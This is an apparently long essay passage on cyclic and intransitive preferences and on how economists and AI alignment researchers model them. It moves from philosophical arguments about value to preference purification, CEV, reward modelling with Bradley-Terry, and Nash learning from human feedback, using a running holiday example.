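Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, argue that value itself may be circular, so that A really is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Baumann describes the kind of example they use, a series of pains that begins with three days of severe torture. Each later pain is slightly milder but lasts much longer, until the last is as mild as a hangnail. Each pain seems worse than the one before, because the extra time outweighs the slight relief. Yet a hangnail, however long it lasts, seems better than three days of torture.

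If this is right, people with cyclic preferences might be judging correctly, and a consistent ranking would be mistaken. A coherent model of human values would then leave something out, as Gerard claims, but for reasons unrelated to evolution.

John Broome replies that "better than" is a comparative, like "taller than". If Tom is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Joe, Tom must be taller than Joe, because being taller means having more height. Likewise, being better means having more goodness. But some relations between pairs can form cycles. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, cites Paul Anand's example against a similar argument about preferences, in which a low-ranked sports team may have just the right players to beat the champions. Temkin thinks that which considerations matter can change from one pair of options to another, which would make "better than"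 more like "beats" than like "taller than".

The grammar of "better" is unlikely to settle this, but there is also reason to distrust the example. Suppose each pain is a tenth milder than the last and lasts twice as long. After 44 steps, the pain is one hundredth as strong as the torture, and the three days have become about 144 billion years, roughly ten times the age of the universe. Nobody has a reliable sense of how bad a hangnail would be for that long, and it might well be worse than three days of torture. If it is not worse, then at some step doubling the duration fails to outweigh making the pain a tenth milder. Both conclusions are surprising, but either would restore a consistent ranking.

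### Describing the options differently

Other preference cycles disappear once we describe the options fully. Suppose a couple undress, make love and dress again every evening. They first prefer being undressed to being dressed, and then prefer the reverse. If they had to pay a stranger a cent for each change, they would lose two cents, but they would probably think the lovemaking was worth it.

People who want to be undressed at ten and dressed at eleven, and who enjoy the hour in between, have not been money-pumped. Their preferences are state-dependent and consistent. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* distinguishes this from a money pump by where people end up. A money pump leaves its victim with a final outcome she likes less than one she could have kept, but it is not irrational to pass through a state that one will later pay to leave.

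Ana could try the same defence. When the dealer asks for a dollar, she might say that she dislikes having paid for a ticket she could have kept for free, and would rather go to the mountains. "The coast with a dollar less" would then be a different option from "the coast with a dollar less when I could have kept the dollar". But if any difference in description can make two options different, nobody's choices can violate transitivity.

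Baumann shows that such redescription also removes transitive preferences. Suppose we describe Ana as preferring "the coast compared with the mountains" to "the mountains compared with the coast", and so on for the other pairs. Her three preferences now concern six different options, so they can't form a circle. But if we redescribe the preferences of someone who ranks the coast above the mountains and the mountains above the city, they also concern six different options, so they can't form a ranking either. Transitivity constrains preferences only when the same option appears in more than one comparison.

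Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson widens this slightly to include outcomes so unlike each other that a rational person would neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Either version lets the couple distinguish between being undressed at ten and at eleven, and probably lets a gambler distinguish between losing money dully and losing it excitingly. Gustafsson argues that Ana is not allowed to distinguish between paying a dollar when she had to and paying it when she didn't.

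This preserves transitivity, but it means we can no longer test whether someone is consistent without first deciding which differences are worth caring about. A person who thinks it matters a great deal whether she could have kept the dollar will not accept that her preference is irrational merely because Gustafsson asserts it.

Broome's principle also creates a problem for anyone who values restlessness *because* it is incoherent. A woman might live for a few years each in Lisbon, Oslo and Rome, and always want to move on to the next. If novelty is a good reason to move, Lisbon after Rome is a different option from Lisbon after years in Lisbon, and her preferences are consistent. Otherwise, her preferences may well be circular, but she has no good reason to move. Any value in her restlessness comes from her love of new places, which a consistent model can include.

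### Circles that may be reasonable

Baumann would answer that good reasons can produce circular preferences even when the person's state doesn't change. His example is Fred, who is deciding where to have lunch. Pizza costs $2, spaghetti costs $4, and saltimbocca, a veal dish, costs $6. Fred doesn't mind paying $2 more for a better meal but does mind paying $4 more. Baumann gives each comparison a score for taste and a score for money.

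| Comparison | Advantage in taste | Advantage in money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

All three totals are positive, so Fred prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann thinks there is nothing wrong with this. A man who cared only about taste and had circular preferences among three fruits would be irrational, but Fred cares about two things, and for one of them small differences don't add up to a large one. Since he likes each lunch less than one of the others, he should just pick one. Baumann believes most important choices in life are like this, because they involve several considerations.

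The scores describe Fred's preferences but don't justify them. Two separate $2 price increases lower his score by a total of 0.002, while a single $4 increase lowers it by 0.799, although he spends the same extra amount. Baumann explains this by saying that options have value only in comparison with others. But what Fred can afford at the end of the year depends on how much he spent on lunch, not on which lunches he compared. He resembles Tversky's car buyer, who accepted one cheap extra after another until he saw the total.

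Accepting such circular preferences also means changing other principles, as Baumann admits. Suppose Ana can enter one of two free draws, and a roll of a die decides what she wins.

| Die | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Coast | Mountains |
| 3 or 4 | Mountains | City |
| 5 or 6 | City | Coast |

Ana prefers what the first draw would give her whatever the die shows, so by the principle of dominance she should prefer the first draw. But both draws give her a one-in-three chance of each holiday. Baumann concludes that dominance needs modifying for people with cyclic preferences.

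He also argues that a reasonable circle can't include both good and bad options, because people could then reasonably prefer something bad to something good. This seems to rule out the self-torturer's circle, since some of its settings are better than never having started and others are worse. At some point the self-torturer must move from a setting that is good, or at least not bad, to a bad one that he prefers.

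Even if Baumann is right about Fred, this would not establish step 3. Baumann uses "rational" to mean only "not irrational", so his argument could show that Fred has no need to get rid of his circular preferences, but not that Fred would lose anything by doing so. Fred might well be glad to care about every dollar equally and to order without cycling through the options.

Veit doubts that there is a single correct theory of rationality by which to judge such cases. Following the biologist Alex Kacelnik, he distinguishes three senses of rationality: good reasoning, which interests philosophers and psychologists; consistent choice, which interests economists; and behaviour that maximises fitness, which interests biologists. The bird that keeps the garden in reserve for a bad day can choose in a circle and still be rational in the biologists' sense. Veit treats transitivity as a simplifying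 assumption that suits some models and not others. Economists need it to assign utilities to options, and it gives good predictions where people's choices fit it well enough, but it can mislead elsewhere.

On this view, the right model of Fred depends on what we want it for. A café owner who wants to predict his orders needs to know about the circle, because adding a $6 dish to the menu may change what he does about the $4 one. A friend helping him save for a holiday can ignore it and set him a budget. To model what Fred values, we have to ask him whether he would mind losing the circle, since we can't work that out from Veit's pluralism.

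## Proposals for modelling one person's values

Step 4 of Gerard's argument is that a coherent model of human preferences misses part of human value. How much it misses depends on what the model's builder does when two preferences conflict. She might decide that one was a mistake, leave the options unranked, ask what the person would want after more thought, or record the conflict. Economists and AI researchers have tried all four approaches. Ana, who prefers the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the city and the city to the coast, is a convenient test case.

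### Treating conflicts as mistakes

In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, so both groups faced the same decision. But the median valuation of the mug was $3.12 among choosers and $7.12 among sellers. Having just been given a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this which valuation is the mistake.

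Many behavioural economists use what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as errors, try to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors, and measure the person's welfare by how far they get what they would have chosen. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, find this approach in much of the field, including in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge*. *Nudge* describes bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

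In 2001, Han Bleichrodt and two co-authors proposed a method for a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient and has only a survey in which the patient made conflicting hypothetical choices. The doctor would fit her answers to a model that allows for distorted probabilities and an extra dislike of losses, remove both effects, and choose a treatment using the preferences that remain. If the patient seems to have treated a 1% risk of paralysis as though it were 5%, the doctor would calculate with 1%. This is right if she misjudged the number, but if she understood it and hated living with any chance of paralysis, the correction removes something she cared about.

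The simplest way to purify Ana's preferences is to assume that she has one fixed ranking and sometimes picks the wrong ticket. Suppose she faces each pair of options 20 times. She takes the coast over the mountains 18 times, the mountains over the city 16 times and the city over the coast 12 times. An economist could then look for the ranking that counts the fewest of these choices as errors.

| Ranking, best first | Errors needed to explain her 60 choices |
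|---|---|
| Coast, mountains, city | 2 + 4 + 12 = 18 |
| City, coast, mountains | 2 + 16 + 8 = 26 |
| Mountains, city, coast | 18 + 4 + 8 = 30 |

The other three rankings need at least 30. So the purified Ana prefers the coast to the city, although the real Ana chose the city more often. If all three of her preferences had been equally strong, the rankings in the table would have tied, and the economist would have needed another reason to pick one, such as knowing that Ana was tired when she compared the coast with the city. This method can't discover a cyclic preference because it assumes that there isn't one.

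Infante and his co-authors object that nobody has shown that consistent preferences lie beneath people's inconsistent choices. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that his information, memory, intelligence and self-control are as good as they could be. SuperReasoner knows what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't settle whether cake or fruit is better, he will still feel drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it.

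Removing all of Joe's mistakes might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on the display. To rule this out, economists have to imagine what the three critics call an inner rational agent, whose consistent preferences would show if human psychology did not interfere. Nobody has explained how this agent would form its preferences. Even if full rationality requires SuperReasoner to rank cake and fruit, he could do so only by making up a ranking, and it would be strange to call that Joe's hidden preference.

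The critics accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as a household paying one supplier more than another would charge for the same electricity. People can judge that choice by the bill, whatever their tastes, but they have no such standard for judging a choice of holiday.

Their objection is weaker for cycles than for choices that depend on how the options are displayed. Hausman defines a preference as a person's overall comparison of how much they value two options, taking into account everything they consider relevant, and argues that such comparisons must be transitive. (*On the Econ within* (2016), the critics' reply to him, acknowledges that he does not fully endorse purification.) If he is right, Ana would withdraw at least one of her three judgements if she reasoned perfectly. But she might have no good reason to adopt the opposite judgement, and purification would then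 leave out her indecision, which is a real feature of what she values even if her cycle is not.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which is about how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can then look for a set of preferences that fits together without making the dubious psychological assumption that somebody inside Ana has reasoned their way to it. But this doesn't settle which consistent ranking the economist should give Ana.

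The mathematician Leonard Savage, who helped found modern expected utility theory, had to remove inconsistencies from his own preferences. He was offered a choice between gambles 1 and 2, and another between gambles 3 and 4. Here are their prizes, shown as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
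| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

Savage first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble is chosen, and on the other tickets gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 to gamble 4. His own theory therefore required him to prefer either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, but did not determine which. He thought that people in this position must reflect and decide whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies. Setting out the tickets this way reassured him that his theory was right. Some people in choice experiments also revise their choices when they see a conflict. A correction that someone makes herself is better evidence of what she values than one an economist calculates for her, but the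 unconscious patient can't make one.

### Ranking only what never conflicts

In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) rank options by a person's choices, without guessing at a hidden ranking. Roughly, they rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim later described this as defining welfare directly in terms of choice rather than well-being or the aims behind the choice.

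A man might choose any sum over $3 instead of a mug but, once he owned the mug, refuse to sell it for less than $7. Whether or not he owns the mug, he would choose $8 over it and choose it over $2, so the economist ranks $8 above the mug and the mug above $2. He would choose $5 over the mug if he didn't own it but would refuse to sell it for $5 if he did, so the economist leaves $5 and the mug unranked.

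To apply the rule to Ana, we also need to know which ticket she takes when all three are on offer. Suppose she always takes the one to the mountains.

| Tickets on offer | Ana takes |
|---|---|
| Coast and mountains | Coast |
| Mountains and city | Mountains |
| Coast and city | City |
| All three | Mountains |

Ana never takes the city when she could have the mountains, so the mountains rank above the city. She never takes the coast when she could have the city, so the city ranks above the coast. When all three are available she takes the mountains, so the coast doesn't rank above the mountains, and there is no circle. When only the mountains and the coast are available she takes the coast, so the mountains don't rank above the coast either. An adviser can still recommend the mountains when all three are available, since nothing ranks above them, and Ana would have taken them anyway.

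Bernheim and Rangel show that their ranking has no cycles under weak assumptions. If every option in a cycle ranked below another option in it, a person offered that set of options could never choose any of them, yet she has to choose something. They also show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what people choose.

If Ana's choice among the three tickets varied from day to day, the economist could not rank them. The same would be true for a woman who didn't care where she went and picked every ticket at random. Someone who saw only the two rankings could not tell which woman was torn and which was indifferent. So if Ana's conflict mattered to her, this method would leave it out, though it would not overrule it.

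Bernheim and Rangel suggest reducing the number of unranked pairs by discarding choices people made when something impaired their attention, their ability to process information or their ability to carry out their plans. Infante and colleagues point out that this is a way of purifying the data. The economist again has to decide which choices were mistakes, but only ignores them rather than replacing them with choices the person never made.

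### What a person would want after more thought

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a method, known as CEV, that would go beyond people's choices. It begins with a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. In a sense, he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Under CEV, an AI would use a detailed model of each person's mind to predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had grown up further together with other people.

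Extrapolation would remove some conflicts by supplying facts. Ana might stop preferring the city to the coast if she knew her hotel was next to a building site. Other conflicts are between what people want and what they want to want. Yudkowsky imagines a man who decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. He actually hates Steve, but he also believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if he felt less hatred. The AI would give weight to his wish to be a better person, so it would leave the murder out of his volition.

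Some wishes might still conflict after all this. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who would not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't. He calls this muddle. Muddle reduces a wish's influence on what the AI does, and does so faster for wishes that something happen than for wishes to prevent something. If Ana's preferences were still circular after extrapolation, the AI would have little reason to book any of the three holidays for her, but it could well stop somebody from cancelling all of them.

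In Yudkowsky's proposal, when wishes are too muddled or too unpredictable, the AI leaves the problem unsolved and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down. It can first try a few variations, such as extrapolating further or evaluating things in a different order. If these don't produce a coherent answer, the procedure should fail, because people may not want anything in the required sense. Yudkowsky called his measures of muddle and unpredictability ad hoc, and by the end of the essay he doubted whether the rules about influence belonged in the AI's initial program.

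CEV doesn't need a utility function for each person. "Coherent" refers mainly to agreement between people, and Yudkowsky accepts that every human being is inconsistent on reflection and that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions". The AI should also count only the desires that a person would want it to count. If Ana thought about her restlessness and wanted to keep it, it would count. Gerard's objection is therefore weaker against CEV than against purification. It still has some force, because contradictory wishes count for less than consistent ones, so someone whose most important values really were contradictory would have less influence than he should.

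*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* questions whether extrapolation would converge on a single answer. It proposes to define human values by a scientific theory of why people have them, ideally including a "theory of errors" about when people are wrong. Under such a theory, Gerard's guess about evolution would matter a great deal, but it would not settle whether restlessness is a value or an error, because an evolutionary origin alone does not count for or against a trait.

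### Values that drift

Armstrong distrusts extrapolation even when it produces an answer. In a 2013 post, he imagines successive versions of himself, the first of whom wants to be more altruistic. Armstrong 2 is perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more, and decides to value all sentient creatures equally. The boundary of sentience is unclear, so Armstrong 4 extends his concern to all living things. The boundary of life is also unclear, so Armstrong 5 includes everything worthwhile, such as art. Armstrong 6 finds beauty in everything and so values everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, and decides he should try to destroy all life and preserve whatever is left.

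Each version of Armstrong wants the change that produces the next, but the first is appalled by the last. Similarly, the self-torturer approves of every turn of the dial but regrets the combined effect. A consistent ranking would not protect Armstrong, because each version of him could have consistent preferences and still want the next change. His remedy is to let his initial values dominate whenever there is a large conflict.

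One reader compared this to children who notice that adults care more about work and less about play, and so look for a safe way to avoid growing up. Another considered having the AI reject any change whose eventual results a person would object to now. Under that rule, a committed racist would never accept a version of his values without the racism, even if he would lose it by learning more. As a compromise, the second reader suggested allowing only two or three steps away from a person's present values, then using the result of those steps to decide whether to permit more.

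Several readers blamed bad reasoning instead. Armstrong 5's decision to value everything worthwhile, for example, amounts only to deciding to value what is valuable, and a more intelligent Armstrong should notice that. Better reasoning may well save him from that ending, but another problem can arise without any mistakes. Nobody can learn everything, so the AI must choose what to tell people and in what order. A later commenter pointed out that a hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about others, and a hundred stories of people mistreating each other might make her care less. All of the stories could be true. What she would want if she knew more could then depend on the order in which she learned it, much as Joe's lunch depends on the layout of the counter.

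Armstrong suggested looking at where extrapolation leads from many starting points. If ten trillion sets of values led to only a thousand end points, he would conclude that the process was flawed, because it would be determining the outcome more than people's own values did. Someone replied that there may be far fewer satisfactory places to end up than places to start. To judge which of them is right, we would need to know both the number of end points and whether people at the starting points would accept where the steps led once they understood them.

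lukstafi told Gerard that people should develop their values at their own pace. Gerard replied that programming such a procedure was the problem, and lukstafi agreed. Elsewhere in the thread, lukstafi took a more specific point from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that a person who has not yet settled on a preference may care about settling it by her own free choice. Suppose an AI could predict that Ana, after a year of thinking about what she likes, would rank the mountains first. If it booked the mountains today, she would get the right holiday but lose the chance to decide. A utility function would have to take account of how she came to choose, as well as the destination, to include that loss.

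CEV partly addresses this. Where nobody can yet predict what people will decide, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave their options open and wait. That is the start of a procedure Gerard could program, but it doesn't cover decisions an AI can predict, and Ana might care just as much about making those herself.

### Separating values from errors

Purification and extrapolation both need to distinguish what people value from what they do by mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that we could not work out what a person values even if we knew what they would do in every possible situation and always favoured the simplest explanation.

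Their proof divides a person into a reward function R, which describes what they value, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both parts from it. This is difficult because the same behaviour can have more than one explanation, as Ana's original circle does.

| | Value of coast | Value of mountains | Value of city | Planning rule |
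|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 3 | 2 | 1 | Take the higher value, except between coast and city |
| Second explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | Take the lower value, except between coast and city |

Both explanations predict that Ana will take the coast over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the coast. But the coast is the best holiday for her on the first explanation and the worst on the second. Neither explanation is simpler. Anyone's behaviour can be explained in two opposite ways like this, because reversing all of a person's values and also their planning rule leaves their behaviour the same. A third explanation is that Ana values nothing, and her planning rule is just a list of her choices.

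Choosing the simplest explanation may even mean choosing the wrong one. A realistic account of human error has to cover tiredness, temptation, forgetfulness and much else, so it is likely to be more complicated than the assumption that every action is exactly what the person wanted.

In practice, everyone would reject the second explanation of Ana's choices, because people don't generally try to get what they value least. That assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from her choices, and the theorem shows only that we need some assumption of this kind. An assumption that separates values from habits is harder to find. Suppose a woman always takes the restaurant seat facing the door. She started after a fire many years ago and has never noticed that she does it, but she is slightly uneasy anywhere else. Perhaps she values safety and has an outdated way of pursuing it, or she now likes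 that seat. If we ask her, she may form a view on the spot instead of reporting one she already had.

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda proposes synthesising a person's preferences into a single utility function, using more than their behaviour. It starts from the judgements people make when they imagine two situations and find one better. Such judgements often conflict, so the agenda proposes weighting them before combining them, and letting people's preferences about their own preferences influence the result.

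A crude way to combine Ana's judgements is to add the weight of each one to the option she prefers and subtract it from the other. If she prefers the coast to the mountains with a weight of 5, the mountains to the city with a weight of 4, and the city to the coast with a weight of 2, the totals are as follows.

- Coast: 5 − 2 = 3
- Mountains: 4 − 5 = −1
- City: 2 − 4 = −2

The other two preferences outweigh the weakest one, and Ana gets a ranking with the coast first. If the weights were equal, all three totals would be zero, and her utility function would match that of someone with no preferences. Then Gerard would be right that the model had lost something, but whether the loss mattered would depend on Ana. If she wanted to keep moving between the three places, Armstrong's method could count that wish too, by assigning utility to sequences of holidays instead of single ones. If she saw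 her circular preferences only as a nuisance, she would probably be glad to lose them.

### Doing without a single ranking

Some models keep the circle. Engineers who train language models on people's choices between possible answers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score and predicts choices from the difference between scores. If Ana followed her circle 70% of the time in each comparison, the best such a model could do would be to give all three holidays the same score and predict 50%. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, published in 2025, Yifan Zhang and co-authors instead give each option several numbers. With two numbers per option, the score of x over y is

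x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

Let the coast be (1, 0), the mountains (−0.5, 0.87) and the city (−0.5, −0.87). The coast then scores 0.87 over the mountains, the mountains 0.87 over the city, and the city 0.87 over the coast. The standard formula for turning a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), gives each of these preferences a probability of about 70%. Zhang and co-authors report that their model can represent cyclic preferences on which any Bradley–Terry model does no better than guessing.

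Step 4 doesn't apply to a model like this, because it covers only models that give each option a single number. But a travel agent couldn't use the model alone to decide which ticket to buy for Ana. He could draw lots, since no destination would beat a random draw from the three more than half of the time, though Ana might reasonably want a better method. The model also reproduces circular preferences that result from carelessness as faithfully as those she would insist on keeping.

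Preferences that change present a further difficulty, because whoever is trying to satisfy them may also be changing them. It might be easier for a booking program to persuade Ana to love the city than to find her an affordable room on the coast. This would be a success if only her later preferences counted, but if only her present ones counted, the program could never help her acquire a new taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and co-authors, 2024) compares eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change, and finds that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious. Armstrong's readers faced much the same dilemma when they discussed giving a person's present self a veto.

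*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper led by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-written by Carroll, proposes that an AI should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected could agree on, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, some of which may have no common measure, and that a utility function loses much of this. For a travel agent, the standards might include being honest about prices, booking what the customer asks for, and not charging her for three exchanges that leave her with her original ticket. An agent who kept to them would not need to rank Ana's holidays, and her circular preferences would not harm her.

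This proposal loses the least of all if Ana's inconsistency is worth keeping, because it leaves her preferences as they are. It is less helpful to someone deciding on another person's behalf. A doctor may try to do what an unconscious patient would have wanted, but if the patient's earlier answers conflict, the doctor still has to decide which to believe.

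## Formal results and data on combining many people's preferences

A language model serves millions of people and learns from the pooled choices of many. Pooled preferences can be circular even when no individual's preferences are. Suppose three friends want to go on holiday together.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Coast | Mountains | City |
| Chloe | Mountains | City | Coast |
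| Dev | City | Coast | Mountains |

Ben and Dev prefer the coast to the mountains, Ben and Chloe prefer the mountains to the city, and Chloe and Dev prefer the city to the coast. Each friend has a consistent ranking, but the majority has the same circular preferences as Ana, so wherever they go, two of the friends would prefer the same alternative.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) illustrates it with the same three rankings. An option that beats each of the others in a majority vote is a Condorcet winner, and the friends don't have one. (May's students chose in a circle for a similar reason, with three criteria in place of three voters.)

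Step 4 of Gerard's argument can be true of a group for a reason unrelated to evolution. No utility function can reproduce the three friends' majority votes, so a model that uses one will leave out a disagreement between people whose individual preferences are consistent, rather than any one person's restlessness.

### Two towns with the same poll results

In one town, a third of the people have Ben's ranking, a third have Chloe's and a third have Dev's. In a second town, everyone has Ana's circular preferences but, like the distracted adviser, follows them only two times out of three. A pollster who asks each person one question will get the same results in both towns. Two-thirds will choose the coast over the mountains, two-thirds the mountains over the city, and two-thirds the city over the coast.

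To tell the towns apart, she has to ask the same person more than one question.

| | Consistent town | Circular town |
|---|---|---|
| People who choose the coast over the mountains | 67% | 67% |
| People whose own three answers form a circle | 0% | 33% |
| People who give the same answer when asked again | 100% | 56% |

In the circular town, the chance of a circle is again 8/27 + 1/27, or one third. People repeat an answer if they follow the circle both times (4/9) or neither time (1/9), so the chance of a repeated answer is 5/9.

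Even these questions would not help if people in the first town drew a new ranking every time someone asked, like the adviser who met his student in different places. They would produce the figures in the right-hand column without ever having a circular preference. Researchers have the same problem with language models' choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes how a model's repeated answers can come from several consistent rankings, and how pooling those answers produces cycles that look incoherent.

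### Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the friends' problem is not limited to majority voting. He assumed that there are at least three options and that each person can rank all of them transitively. He then looked for a method that turns any set of such rankings into a transitive ranking for the group and meets three conditions.

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
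- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem, published in 1950, shows that no such method exists. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes the theorem as formally a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox.

If people can have circular preferences too, the first condition alone can rule out a consistent group ranking. Suppose all three friends had Ana's preferences. The condition would then require the group to prefer the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the city and the city to the coast. Letting one person decide everything would give the group a transitive ranking if that person's preferences were consistent, but not if that person were Ana.

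If we stop requiring the group's preferences to be transitive, majority voting meets all three conditions. It works as well for Ana as for Ben because it uses only their answers about each pair. But the group's preferences can then form a circle, in which case the group needs another way to choose a holiday.

In 1955 another economist, John Harsanyi, got a more encouraging result by assuming more about individuals. In his theorem, every person's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and so do the group's. If everyone prefers one gamble to another, or everyone is indifferent between them, the group must agree. The group's utility for each option x must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

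U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + w₃u₃(x)

Suppose each friend gives 1 to their first choice and 0 to their last. For their second choices, Ben gives 0.6 to the mountains, Chloe gives 0.9 to the city and Dev gives 0.5 to the coast. With equal weights, the coast gets 1.5, the mountains 1.6 and the city 1.9. They should go to the city, mainly because Chloe likes it almost as much as her first choice. The majority votes ignored how strongly each person felt, which is why they could not settle the matter. (The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so somebody still has to decide whose feelings count for how much.)

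Harsanyi's formula works for the other three people but can't include Ana, because she has no utility function. Giving her the same utility for all three places would raise every total equally, so she would have no more influence than someone who didn't care where they went. Before including her, we would have to replace her circular preferences with a ranking, and the theorem provides no method for doing that.

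### How one score erases a circle

Engineers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If A and B have the scores a and b, then

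P(A over B) = σ(a − b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of about 0.85 gives 70%.

Suppose people compare each pair of three answers 100 times. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times, and C beats A 70 times. The scores that fit best are those for which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A beat B 70 times and C 30 times, so

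100σ(a − b) + 100σ(a − c) = 70 + 30 = 100

Because σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1, this holds only if a − b = c − a, which puts a halfway between b and c. By the same reasoning, b is halfway between a and c, and c is halfway between a and b. Three numbers can satisfy this only if they are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair, as it did for Ana.

The result also depends on which comparisons people made. If nobody had compared A with C, the best-fitting scores would put A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. The model would then predict that people choose A over C 84% of the time, even though they choose C 70% of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this sensitivity as a key limitation of RLHF.

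A single score per answer can also mislead when there is no cycle.

| Pair | People's choices | Best prediction from one score per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 62% |
| B over C | 73% | 62% |
| A over C | 62% | 73% |

Most people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the majority preference is transitive, yet every prediction is 11 percentage points off. We can see why by converting the percentages into log-odds, which are the score differences that would produce them. These are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −0.5 for C over A. Score differences must add up to zero going from A to B to C and back to A, but these add up to 1.5.

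*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits such preferences into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Here the cyclic part is 0.5 for each step of the circle. Subtracting it leaves 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which fits scores of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The cyclic part causes an actual cycle only if it outweighs the linear part, so a failed fit alone doesn't show that people's preferences run in a circle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) provides a test for whether there is a cyclic part at all.

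### Methods that keep the circle

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers as input and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it doesn't have to score each answer separately, it can represent all three 70% preferences.

The preference model alone doesn't determine which answer to give. Munos and his co-authors treat this as a game between two language models, each trying to produce the answer that people prefer. A model's policy is the probability with which it gives each answer. The aim is to find the policy that does best against its most effective opponent:

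max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by changing it, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

To solve the example, let p, q and r be the probabilities of giving A, B and C. If both players give the same answer, each has a 50% chance of winning.

| The opponent always gives | Chance that people prefer our answer |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5p + 0.3q + 0.7r |
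| B | 0.7p + 0.5q + 0.3r |
| C | 0.3p + 0.7q + 0.5r |

These chances always add up to 1.5, so they can't all be above 50%. The best we can do is exactly 50% against each opponent. The first row equals 0.5 only if q = r, and the second only if p = r, so each answer should have a probability of one third. Any other policy would lose to at least one opponent more than half the time. For example, a policy that always gave A would lose to C 70% of the time.

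*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning arrives at a maximal lottery, which is a solution to a voting problem, provided that people who are indifferent between two answers pick one at random. A maximal lottery is a random choice among options that no other random choice would beat in a majority comparison. It always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, and otherwise divides the probability among several options.

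The researchers tested this by training a small language model to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 invented comparisons for each experiment. When the invented people's rankings produced a majority cycle, a model trained by a method related to Nash learning named red, blue and green about a third of the time each, while one trained by RLHF always named green. In theory the three colours should have scored equally, but chance variation in training can put one slightly ahead, and RLHF then favours it. Engineers usually penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour, which would weaken this effect but preserve the original model's habits.

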